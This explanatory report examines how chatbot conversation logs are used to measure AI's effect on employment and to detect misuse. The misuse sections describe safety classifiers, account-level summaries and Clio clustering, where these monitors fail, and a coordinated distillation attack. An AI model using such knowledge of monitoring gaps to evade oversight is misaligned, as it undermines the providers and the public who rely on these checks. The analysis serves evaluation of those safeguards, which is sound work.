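But 600 of them come from students, tourists and people reading foreign websites, who would never have hired a translator. The other 200 come from translators, or from companies that would have paid one. Someone spends 12 minutes checking each of those 200.

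| | Conversations | Hours saved | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automated conversations | 800 | 400 | 10 |
| Those that replace paid work | 200 | 100 | 2.5 |
| After subtracting time for checking | 200 | 60 | 1.5 |

A count of translation work lost to chatbots should include conversations with people who aren't translators. A manager who has a chatbot translate a brochure instead of sending it to an agency also takes work from a translator, but researchers can't distinguish such cases from the rest in the log.

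Employers may not cut even the 60 hours from their payroll. *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), an Anthropic study with the same title as Microsoft's, reports on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, one executive found that employees were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Another company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes while others still take over ten, and managers have struggled to persuade staff to accept twice the workload.

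### When customers buy more

Cheaper work can also attract more customers. Suppose an agency's ten translators produce 400 pages a week at one hour per page, and AI cuts the time to 36 minutes. If the agency passes the whole saving on, and labour is its only cost, its price falls by 40%. The number of translators it then needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With an elasticity of e, the hours of work are:

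hours = 400 × 0.6^(1 − e)

| Elasticity | Pages sold | Hours of work | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 240 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 516 | 310 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 667 | 400 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 861 | 516 | 12.9 |

Employment falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Steele and Cruz connect the second case with the Jevons paradox, the 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. If the agency instead keeps its old price and takes the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more translations, and six translators are enough.

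Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument in May. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to become all of what people do. For that to keep everyone employed, output has to grow tenfold. Demand for software might conceivably grow that much, but a payroll department issues only as many payslips as the company has employees. Lichtenberg adds that markets need time to adjust in this way, while Amodei expects AI to advance faster than earlier technologies did.

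### The tasks that remain

Steele and Cruz use a standard economic formula to show how much depends on the work that AI doesn't do. A firm produces Y reports from a technology input A and an amount of analysts' time H:

Y = [0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily technology can replace people. With 10 units of each input, the firm produces 10 reports. If AI doubles the effective technology to 20, output rises to 13.3 reports when ρ is −1 (technology is a poor substitute for analysts) and to 14.8 when ρ is 0.8 (technology is a good substitute).

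The two cases differ much more if the firm still wants only 10 reports. Solving the formula for H shows that the firm then needs 6.7 units of analysts' time in the first case and 1.8 in the second. A usage log could look the same in both cases, because it records how much the firm uses the AI, not how many analysts the firm could do without.

Job losses also depend on whether a firm can combine the remaining work into fewer jobs. Suppose AI takes over 24 of the 40 hours in a translator's week, leaving 16 hours of discussions with clients and final corrections. An agency with ten translators would have 160 hours of work left and could manage with four people. Ten companies with one translator each would have the same total, but each would still need somebody who can do the work. Those ten jobs may become part-time or include other duties before any disappear.

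Automation can affect pay and employment differently. Steele and Cruz summarise research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who find that automating the expert tasks in an occupation opens it to more people but lowers wages, while automating the simple tasks does the reverse. If AI drafts translations, for example, more people may be able to do the remaining work, and existing translators may keep their jobs at lower pay.

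### Why neighbouring tasks matter

The time AI saves also depends on the order of the tasks. Demirer and colleagues point out that when someone hands AI several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, only the last result needs checking.

Suppose a translator first compiles a glossary of technical terms and then drafts the translation. Compiling the glossary by hand takes 10 minutes. AI gets it right 80% of the time, and checking its version takes 12 minutes. If the AI tries again after each failed check, using it takes an average of 12 / 0.8 = 15 minutes of the translator's time, so if the glossary is considered alone, it is faster to compile it by hand.

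AI gets the draft right 90% of the time when the glossary is correct, and checking the draft takes 20 minutes. If the translator compiles the glossary and AI writes the draft, the total is 10 + 20 / 0.9 = 32.2 minutes. If AI does both, the translator checks only the draft, and the total is 20 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 27.8 minutes. It is therefore faster to have AI compile the glossary as well, even though the translator could compile it in less time than it would take to have AI compile it and then check it separately.

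Two occupations with the same exposure, or share of tasks that AI can do, can therefore have different prospects. Suppose two jobs each consist of six steps that take a person 20 minutes each. AI can do three of the steps, each with a 90% success rate, and a check takes 20 minutes however many steps it covers. If the three steps are adjacent, one check covers them all, and they take an average of 20 / 0.9³ = 27 minutes instead of 60. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, each needs its own check, and the three take an average of 67 minutes. The worker in the second job would be better off without AI, even though half of the steps are exposed in both jobs.

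AI progress can also have sudden effects. In the job with adjacent steps, using AI saves nothing until its success rate on each step passes about 69%, when it becomes worth handing over all three steps at once. Usage trends from earlier years would be of little help in predicting that change.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory using the first Economic Index dataset. They took the order of steps from a catalogue in which practitioners describe business processes, and separately had a language model put the tasks of O\*NET occupations in sequence. In both orderings, the steps that people do with AI were adjacent far more often than expected by chance. A step was also more likely to involve AI when its neighbours did, even in comparisons of similar steps from different workflows. People used AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps exposed to AI were more scattered.

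These results fit the theory, but neighbouring tasks are often about the same subject, so errors in matching conversations to tasks could produce some of this clustering. Chains are also hard to see in usage data because Anthropic gives each conversation only one task label.

### Microsoft's clarification

Microsoft's ranking of occupations by how well AI applies to their work soon circulated as a list of jobs that AI would eliminate. The researchers responded in *Applicability vs. job displacement* that their study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated", and that they had explicitly cautioned in the paper against using it that way. The paper's original subtitle was "Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI", but the later version refers to measuring the "applicability" of AI to occupations.

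The researchers explain that a high score means a chatbot could be useful for parts of the work. O\*NET may list "writing reports" as a task, for example, but it leaves out the judgement and expertise that go into writing a good one. They also say it is very difficult or nearly impossible to tell whether a Copilot conversation took place at work. They think their current method is unlikely to support firm conclusions about displacement.

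Microsoft sells AI to employers and has an interest in calming fears of job losses, but its account of the method is correct. The score can't show that translators will lose their jobs or that their jobs are safe.

### Observed exposure and unemployment

To find out whether heavy AI use leads to displacement, researchers have to compare it with employment data. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, did this in March 2026 with a measure they call observed exposure. It gives a task a score of zero unless a language model could at least double the speed of the work, alone or with additional software, and the task appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Steele and Cruz put the minimum at 100 queries in data from August and November 2025. Other tasks get this score:

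task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. Suppose workers in an occupation spend half their time on a task with an automated share of 60%, 30% of their time on a task that people do only in collaboration with Claude, and 20% on one that doesn't appear in the data. The task scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the occupation's exposure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

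The formula assumes that collaborative use threatens a job half as much as automated use does. No evidence establishes that weight, and an occupation could reach 50% exposure even if its workers only used AI collaboratively. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had zero exposure.

Massenkoff and McCrory first compared the measure with the US government's employment projections to 2034. For every additional 10 points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. A measure based only on what AI could theoretically do showed no such relationship, which suggests that usage data add useful information. But the comparison uses projected rather than actual employment, and the two economists say that past projections were little better than extending existing trends.

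Their main test used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This method, called difference in differences, removes changes that affect both groups equally. For example, if unemployment rose from 2.5% to 3.1% among exposed workers and from 5.0% to 5.5% among the others, the estimated effect would be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points.

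The estimate was a small increase that they couldn't distinguish from zero. They calculate that the test could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point. The 2007–2009 recession doubled the national unemployment rate. If AI did the same to exposed workers, raising their rate from 3% to 6%, the test should detect it. A rise from 3% to 3.5% would probably go unnoticed, although it would mean a sixth more unemployed people in those occupations.

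McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative increase in unemployment, according to Lichtenberg. McCrory also pointed out that there is no occupation in O\*NET for which Claude handles every task, and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

### Hiring of young workers

Unemployment figures can miss people who never got a first job. New graduates often have no previous occupation to record, and some go back to education instead of looking for work. So Massenkoff and McCrory also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In occupations with no exposure, the rate stayed at about 2% a month. In highly exposed occupations, it fell by about half a percentage point, and the average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

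The 14% figure was only just statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment and hiring for younger and older workers, which makes four tests. If AI had no effect in any of them, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 19%. But they had a good reason to look at young workers, because an earlier study had found a decline in that group.

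Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). According to Massenkoff and McCrory, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 6–16%, mostly because employers hired fewer people rather than because more people left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the automation and augmentation labels from the first Economic Index report and, as Steele and Cruz explain, found declines in the occupations where AI could fully automate tasks rather than just assist with them.

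This split is the best evidence so far that the automation label measures something relevant to employment. The labels contain many errors, but random errors would make the two groups of occupations look more alike, so they probably didn't create the difference. A more serious concern is that occupations with a lot of automated use may differ in some other way that affects hiring.

Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in entry-level employment. Steele and Cruz cite a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, who analyzed job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025 and found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. Remote work makes it harder to train beginners, and it became common shortly before generative AI did. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs that people can do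 remotely are mostly the ones that AI can help with, with a correlation of 0.7 in Lambert and Schindler's data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without technology firms and without occupations suited to remote work, and reported that their findings held. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because leaving out remote jobs also leaves out much of the office work in which people use AI most. Remote work may even have helped firms adopt AI. Steele and Cruz cite research by Schubert, who found that firms that moved further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in job postings. Schubert argues that writing down procedures for remote staff also makes it easier to delegate the work to AI.

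Another study, by the payments company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, linked AI spending to job growth rather than job losses. Among nearly 22,000 firms, the third that spent the most on AI grew their headcount by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But they spent an average of only $33 per employee per month, so a firm with 100 employees would have spent less than $40,000 a year on AI while adding about ten people over the two years. Steele and Cruz doubt that so little spending caused so much growth, and it seems more likely that growing firms buy more AI.

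### Hiring at Anthropic

Researchers working inside companies can link AI use to particular teams and ask managers why they hired fewer people. Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic's workforce in October 2026, using employment records, usage data, staff surveys and 17 interviews. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study by 华尔街见闻, reports that junior staff made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and that their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

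These figures are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 210 to 420. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) states that "headcount dropped from about 21% to 14%", which readers could easily take to mean that Anthropic had cut staff.

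There is fairly good evidence that AI contributed to the change. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. Still, Anthropic is a sought-after employer that can easily attract experienced engineers, so it might have hired fewer beginners even without AI.

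The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted AI agents with 74 who hadn't. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that engineers produced much more code after adopting agents and that they deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But engineers chose when to start using agents. If they tended to start when they had a big project to finish, they would have produced some of the extra code without agents.

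Anthropic still needs its engineers because the agents produce more than people can supervise, a clear case of remaining tasks preserving jobs. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimate that reading a week's output from one engineer's agents would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, and the share of employees' time spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

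However, those tasks mostly suit experienced people. Hochstein explains that junior engineers usually carry out well-defined assignments, which managers now feel able to give agents. Managers don't yet trust agents with work that needs a senior engineer's judgement and independence. Hochstein warns that if other companies do the same, the industry will eventually run short of senior engineers, because they all start as junior engineers.

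Bot Mutiny adds that researchers the Guardian interviewed questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. The company has an obvious interest in showing that its product makes staff more productive. It is also a very unusual employer, because it builds the AI it uses and was hiring very quickly.

### Hiring at 58 other companies

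Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory's November interviews cover more ordinary employers, including law firms and old manufacturers. Two thirds of the 58 companies had hired less because of AI, according to 虎嗅网. Only two had eliminated positions and laid people off because of automation, while another five had dismissed staff who refused to use AI.

Nine companies had cut outside contracts, many with suppliers abroad, for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. One financial company had dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. An American household survey can't detect job losses abroad, so part of the displacement from American companies' use of AI may appear in other countries' employment figures.

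Reduced hiring is hard to count because estimates depend on what managers think they would have done without AI. Six startups estimated that without AI they would need an average of four times as many employees. For a startup with 15 employees, that would imply 45 missing jobs. But the same startup might never have raised enough money to pay 60 people, in which case AI created 15 jobs and eliminated none.

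Of the AI uses for which interviewees named a benefit, 55% increased the company's output, for example through faster work or new products, and 19% cut costs. This suggests that most companies were using AI to do more, although a company that produces more with the same staff can still take business and jobs from its competitors. All 58 companies were Claude customers, so the sample excludes companies that didn't use Claude and lost business to a rival that used AI.

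### What users expect

Anthropic surveyed Claude users to test the link between automation and displacement from the workers' side. People with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. If handing tasks to AI put people's own jobs at risk, those who do it most might be expected to worry most.

Enthusiasm for AI could explain both the delegating and the optimism. Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm, and the result hardly changed. A bigger weakness is that the survey reached people who were still using Claude regularly. A translator whose clients had switched to AI might no longer have a reason to use it.

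Respondents were more worried about other people's jobs than their own. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38% of those (about 4% of all respondents) gave AI as a reason. But more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job. This matches the pattern in the hiring studies, though respondents may have been repeating what they had read about those studies.

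### Activity and output

All these comparisons become less informative if AI use rises much faster than the amount of finished work. For example, AI might let a software company's developers write three times as much code while the company releases only 1.5 times as many products.

Each release then involves twice as much code as before. Some of the extra code may improve existing products without leading to a new release. Some may be waiting for people to test it and decide whether to use it, much like the way Anthropic's agents wait for their engineers.

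Usage logs measure activity, so they would make AI's effect on Anthropic look much larger than the company's number of releases does. Its engineers each made 5.1 times as many code submissions as in December 2025, but that doesn't mean one engineer now does the work of five. Employment depends on how much customers want the finished product and how many people it takes to produce it.

### Are the logs an early warning?

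Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) describes observed exposure as part of an early-warning system for white-collar job losses. There is a reasonable case for using it that way. Companies usually stop hiring before they lay people off, so early displacement would look like flat unemployment and weaker hiring of young people. The decline in hiring appears among young workers, in exposed occupations, and particularly where AI use is automated. Managers at Anthropic and at most of the 58 companies say AI is one of their reasons for hiring less. Usage data are also available within weeks and describe individual tasks, whereas a household survey can detect job losses only after they happen.

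However, nobody has yet used the logs to predict a decline in hiring, only to help explain one that was already under way. Massenkoff and McCrory found that hiring in exposed and unexposed occupations diverged in 2024, but their usage data come from 2025. Even the first Economic Index sample began only in December 2024.

False alarms are also a risk. Massenkoff and McCrory recall an earlier study that estimated about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. Over the following decade, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. Steele and Cruz compared six projections of which occupations AI will affect and found that they differed markedly, so the list of occupations in danger depends heavily on the method. A list based on Claude's traffic will also feature programmers prominently, partly because Claude is popular with them.

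On this evidence, the logs are useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but they can't yet show how many jobs are at risk or when they might be lost. Anthropic could test the logs properly by fixing each occupation's exposure score now and publishing a forecast of hiring for the next two years. Researchers could then check whether it was more accurate than a forecast based on remote work, past trends or theoretical exposure alone.

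## Finding misuse in conversation logs

Providers also search their logs for people who use a chatbot for fraud, spam or anything else its rules prohibit. Investigators need to identify the particular accounts responsible, so a wrong label can let an abuser carry on or put an innocent person under suspicion. Economists studying jobs can accept some wrong labels if they know the error rate, because they are estimating a total.

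### Known harms and unexpected patterns

The most direct method is to run a classifier for each kind of harm that the provider prohibits. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several that run at once while people are chatting. Each is a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation. If a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a few cases it can stop Claude from replying. Anthropic may then warn the user or close the account.

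A classifier reduces each exchange to a score, which makes some kinds of abuse hard to detect. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a post from Anthropic's safeguards researchers, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single request looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking visits. Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody trained them to detect, and staff can't read all the unflagged conversations to find them.

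Clio works the other way round. Investigators look through its clusters for anything suspicious, so nobody has to define the harm in advance.

Sumers and colleagues developed another method for examining one account at a time. A model condenses each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report that rates the possible harm and cites exchanges for a person to check. Staff judged 96% of the exchange summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The post calls the account reports "highly reliable" but doesn't give their precision or how many abusive accounts they missed.

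| Method | What it examines | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One exchange or conversation | Harms that staff have defined | New harms, and requests that are harmful only in bulk |
| Account report | One account's history | Ordinary requests that add up to abuse | Abuse spread over many accounts |
| Clio | Conversations from many accounts | The same activity repeated many times | Single cases |

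### How safety staff use Clio

For safety work, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's usual privacy layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the automated audit of cluster descriptions. A minimum size could hide a group of conversations from three accounts, which might be what an investigator is looking for. Authorised staff can also link results to accounts and open individual conversations. Clio's reputation for preserving privacy is therefore based on the research version, and users who want to know who might read their chats need to know about both versions.

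Access is limited, and Tamkin and colleagues write that designated safety team members review a suspicious cluster before anyone acts on it. The safety runs also cover some API traffic but exclude trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

An investigator usually starts from the cluster titles. The title "incite hateful behavior", an example from Tamkin and colleagues' public summary, describes something Anthropic prohibits, so staff would look at the accounts behind that cluster. At the time, Anthropic took no automated action based only on clusters, because a cluster can include people who have done nothing wrong. Even if the 3% error rate from the 2024 tests applied here, a correctly titled cluster of 1,000 conversations would contain about 30 that didn't clearly belong.

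Research runs can also reveal violations, in which case Anthropic shares the aggregated results, but not the conversations, with its safeguards team.

### The published cases

In late September 2024, a large cluster of requests for keywords about the same topic led Anthropic to the search-engine spam network mentioned earlier. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together, and removed them.

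Clio also grouped sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt. Anthropic prohibits explicit content but generally doesn't close an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In another case, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude without permission. Because Clio compares meaning, it could group some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

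These cases are good evidence that grouping can expose coordinated abuse. They don't show how reliably, because Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, or how many networks Clio missed and Anthropic later found by other means.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic attributes the accounts to three rival AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it says were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as many legitimate users do. The purpose became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Even then, the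 text couldn't show who was responsible, so Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

Anthropic has also used Clio to watch for problems nobody had predicted. Before the 2024 US election, Claude judged whether each conversation in a sample related, even loosely, to American politics or voting, and Clio grouped the ones that did. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, have staff read some conversations, and remove accounts where they found violations.

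Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibit this, but many people would consider it legitimate. A provider that allowed campaigning would have found much less election misuse in the same logs, so the number of violations depends partly on how strict the rules are.

The other period of close monitoring followed the October 2024 launch of computer use, which let Claude operate a computer. Anthropic used account reports and ran Clio on conversations involving the feature. The reports flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although the instructions hadn't listed that harm. Those attempts presumably came from testers, since Sumers and colleagues write that the most harmful behaviour by anyone else was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic had already identified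 spam as a risk in tests before the launch, so the monitoring mostly confirmed an expected problem.

### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors rate the same conversations, their disagreements are a good place to look for errors. Tamkin and colleagues used this method to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They randomly sampled 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was. A score of 1 meant completely harmless, such as a chat about favourite books, and 5 meant something like an explicit threat of violence.

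The researchers then compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose exactly in line. About half of the variation in one measure (0.71² ≈ 0.50) was therefore associated with variation in the other. The agreement is fairly strong, but the two measures still differ for many clusters.

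Clusters with many flags but low concern scores pointed to false alarms. Besides the job seekers' CVs mentioned earlier, the classifiers had flagged programming questions about security and networks, conversations about choosing a profile picture, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, which contain many violent words.

A high concern score in a cluster with few flagged conversations suggested that the classifiers had missed some misuse. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

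Comparing whole clusters lets staff correct a class of errors at once. A reader might take one wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons game for an accident, but staff who see a cluster of them can identify the pattern and fix it.

The comparison doesn't show which detector is right, however. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth, based on a test of the 200 conversations they had also used to check Clio's summaries. A person and the model rated each conversation, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84. Since half the conversations came from flagged traffic, the test probably included many clear cases at both ends of the scale, which are easier to rank than borderline ones. A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the scores, so it could still be perfect if the model rated every harmless conversation as a 2.

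A concern score doesn't measure rule-breaking either. The prompt gives possible self-harm as an example of a 4, but someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be asking for help rather than abusing the product. A request for search-engine keywords would probably score 1, so the spam network would have appeared among the clusters that both detectors rated harmless. In the role-play cluster, some of the 69% of conversations that weren't flagged may have been fiction that the rules allowed.

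The hardest errors to find are cases that both detectors miss. Suppose staff confirm 80 real cases among the first detector's flags and 60 among the second's, with 48 cases in both. The first detector found 48 of the second's 60, or 80%. If the detectors miss cases independently, the first detector's 80 cases should be about 80% of all real cases, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so both missed about eight.

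Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. But two language models trained by the same company are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If both misinterpret the same slang, the cases that contain it will be missing from both lists, and the estimate of eight will be too low.

### Why most flags can be wrong

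Serious misuse is probably rare, and this limits any detector. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse. A classifier catches 95% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99.5% of the others (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
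| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are correct, a precision of 1.9%. The classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 harmless conversations, but there are almost 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Reporting the number of flags as the amount of misuse would overstate it by a factor of about 51.

Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 100 cases would still have a precision of about 2%. To make half of the flags correct without changing the sensitivity, the provider would need to cut false alarms from 5,000 to 95, which requires a specificity of about 99.99%.

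Checking the 5,095 flagged conversations for those false alarms, at three minutes each, would take a reviewer about 255 hours. At ChatGPT's scale, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5% of messages would produce over 12 million false alarms a day. OpenAI doesn't publish its classifiers' error rates, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

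Providers can reduce the problem by checking the flags with a second detector. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the 5,000 false alarms. That leaves about 86 true flags and 100 false ones, for a precision of 46%. But the second detector might make many of the same mistakes as the first. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, 1,000 would remain and precision would be 8%.

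Searching where misuse is more common also helps, which is one advantage of screening for political conversations before an election. Suppose all 100 harmful conversations were among 10,000 about politics. If the classifier ran only on those 10,000, it would produce 95 true flags and about 50 false ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the screening misses none of the harmful conversations and that the classifier is as accurate on political arguments as on recipes, when it is probably less accurate.

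Investigators can also wait for several flags on the same account. If mistakes were independent, a harmless user with 20 conversations would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of getting three or more flags, while someone who misused the chatbot in all 20 would get about 19 flags. But real mistakes aren't independent. A Dungeons & Dragons player who writes about combat every evening could collect more flags than a careful fraudster.

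Grouping the flagged conversations can deal with some of these repeated errors. If the players' conversations form one cluster, an investigator can check a few and dismiss hundreds of false alarms. But a real threat in the same cluster might be dismissed with them.

### Intent, divided activity and single cases

A log records what someone wrote, which may not show what they intend to do. A question about poisons could come from a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems may detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. OpenAI therefore has people review flagged activity and lets users appeal. Human reviewers may understand the context better than a classifier, but they know little about the person's life outside the chat.

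A case in Canada shows how hard this judgement is. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means or timing. It would have reported the account under the new criteria.

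The detector flagged the attacker's conversations, but OpenAI misjudged what they meant. Looser criteria for contacting the police should catch more people like this attacker, but they will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. The letter doesn't include the number of other banned accounts that looked equally worrying, so outsiders can't estimate how many harmless people would be affected.

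The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. If a provider can't connect a person's two accounts, each one will show only part of what that person has written.

The same happens when someone uses several companies' chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a harmful project may be spread over requests to different models, in which case no single provider's log contains all of it. Providers can fill some of the gaps with outside information. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators learn of some suspicious activity from intelligence partners and public sources. Providers' threat reports can therefore include cases that log analysis alone would never have found.

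Clio is poorly suited to finding a single serious case, even without a minimum cluster size. It might group one conversation about planning a real attack with conversations about writing crime novels. A classifier or an account report is more likely to catch such a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues therefore say that Clio can't prove that a harmful behaviour is absent.

### Descriptions that "assume the worst"

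Clio can miss rare cases, and it can also make ordinary conversations sound dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic warned outside researchers that Clio's cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Anthropic's examples include describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and labelling a correct answer "overconfidence" because Claude hadn't hedged it.

Anthropic gives two reasons. The first is that the prompts favour finding as much harm as possible over avoiding false alarms. They include instructions to describe harmful topics without hesitation and to be specific about them. In the 2024 versions, the slight preference for clearly harmful titles, mentioned earlier, applied when Claude proposed and merged broader categories. The prompts also include an instruction to assume neither good nor bad faith, but it evidently doesn't offset the other instructions.

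The second reason is the same tendency of Claude's that makes forced answers misleading, which can cause exaggeration to build up from one step to the next. Summaries of conversations with several topics favour the more harmful requests, the cluster's description tends to emphasise its most worrying summaries, and the broader category may get its name from its most worrying clusters.

Suppose a cluster contains 200 conversations about tenancy disputes, and in 20 of them a landlord asks how to force out a tenant illegally. Claude might call the cluster "Help landlords carry out illegal evictions". A reader who counted all 200 conversations as misuse would overstate the amount of misuse tenfold, and the other 180 might include tenants asking about their rights.

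In the 2024 accuracy tests, by contrast, reviewers of clusters of flagged conversations most often rejected a title for describing the type of harm too vaguely. A safety classifier had already flagged these conversations, so a strongly worded title was more likely to be justified. Titles probably overstate harm more in ordinary traffic, where most conversations are harmless and Claude has to look harder for something to criticise.

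An alarming cluster title does little harm in an investigation, because staff can open the conversations and see that most of the users are tenants. Outside researchers can't check this, because they have only the cluster's description and size.

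## Judging whether misuse is increasing

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the six months before. People may have been abusing Claude more often, but it's also possible that more people were using it, or that Anthropic had become better at catching abusers. A count of detected cases depends on all three:

detections = traffic × true rate × share caught

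Traffic is the number of conversations, the true rate is the share of them that involve misuse, and the share caught is the fraction of those cases that the provider finds. Real counts also include false alarms.

Suppose traffic grows by half in a year and better classifiers raise the share of misuse caught from 40% to 55%, while the true rate of misuse stays the same.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
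|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 150 million | +50% |
| True rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Cases of misuse | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
| Share caught | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Detections | 4,000 | 8,250 | +106% |
| Missed cases | 6,000 | 6,750 | +12.5% |

Detections have doubled, but the share of conversations that involve misuse has not risen. The total amount of misuse has grown by half, which matters to its victims. A headline about "rising AI misuse" could refer to the increase in detections or the increase in total misuse.

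Detections can also fall while misuse rises. If abusers had learned to disguise their requests and the share caught had dropped to 25%, the provider would have detected only 3,750 cases in the second year.

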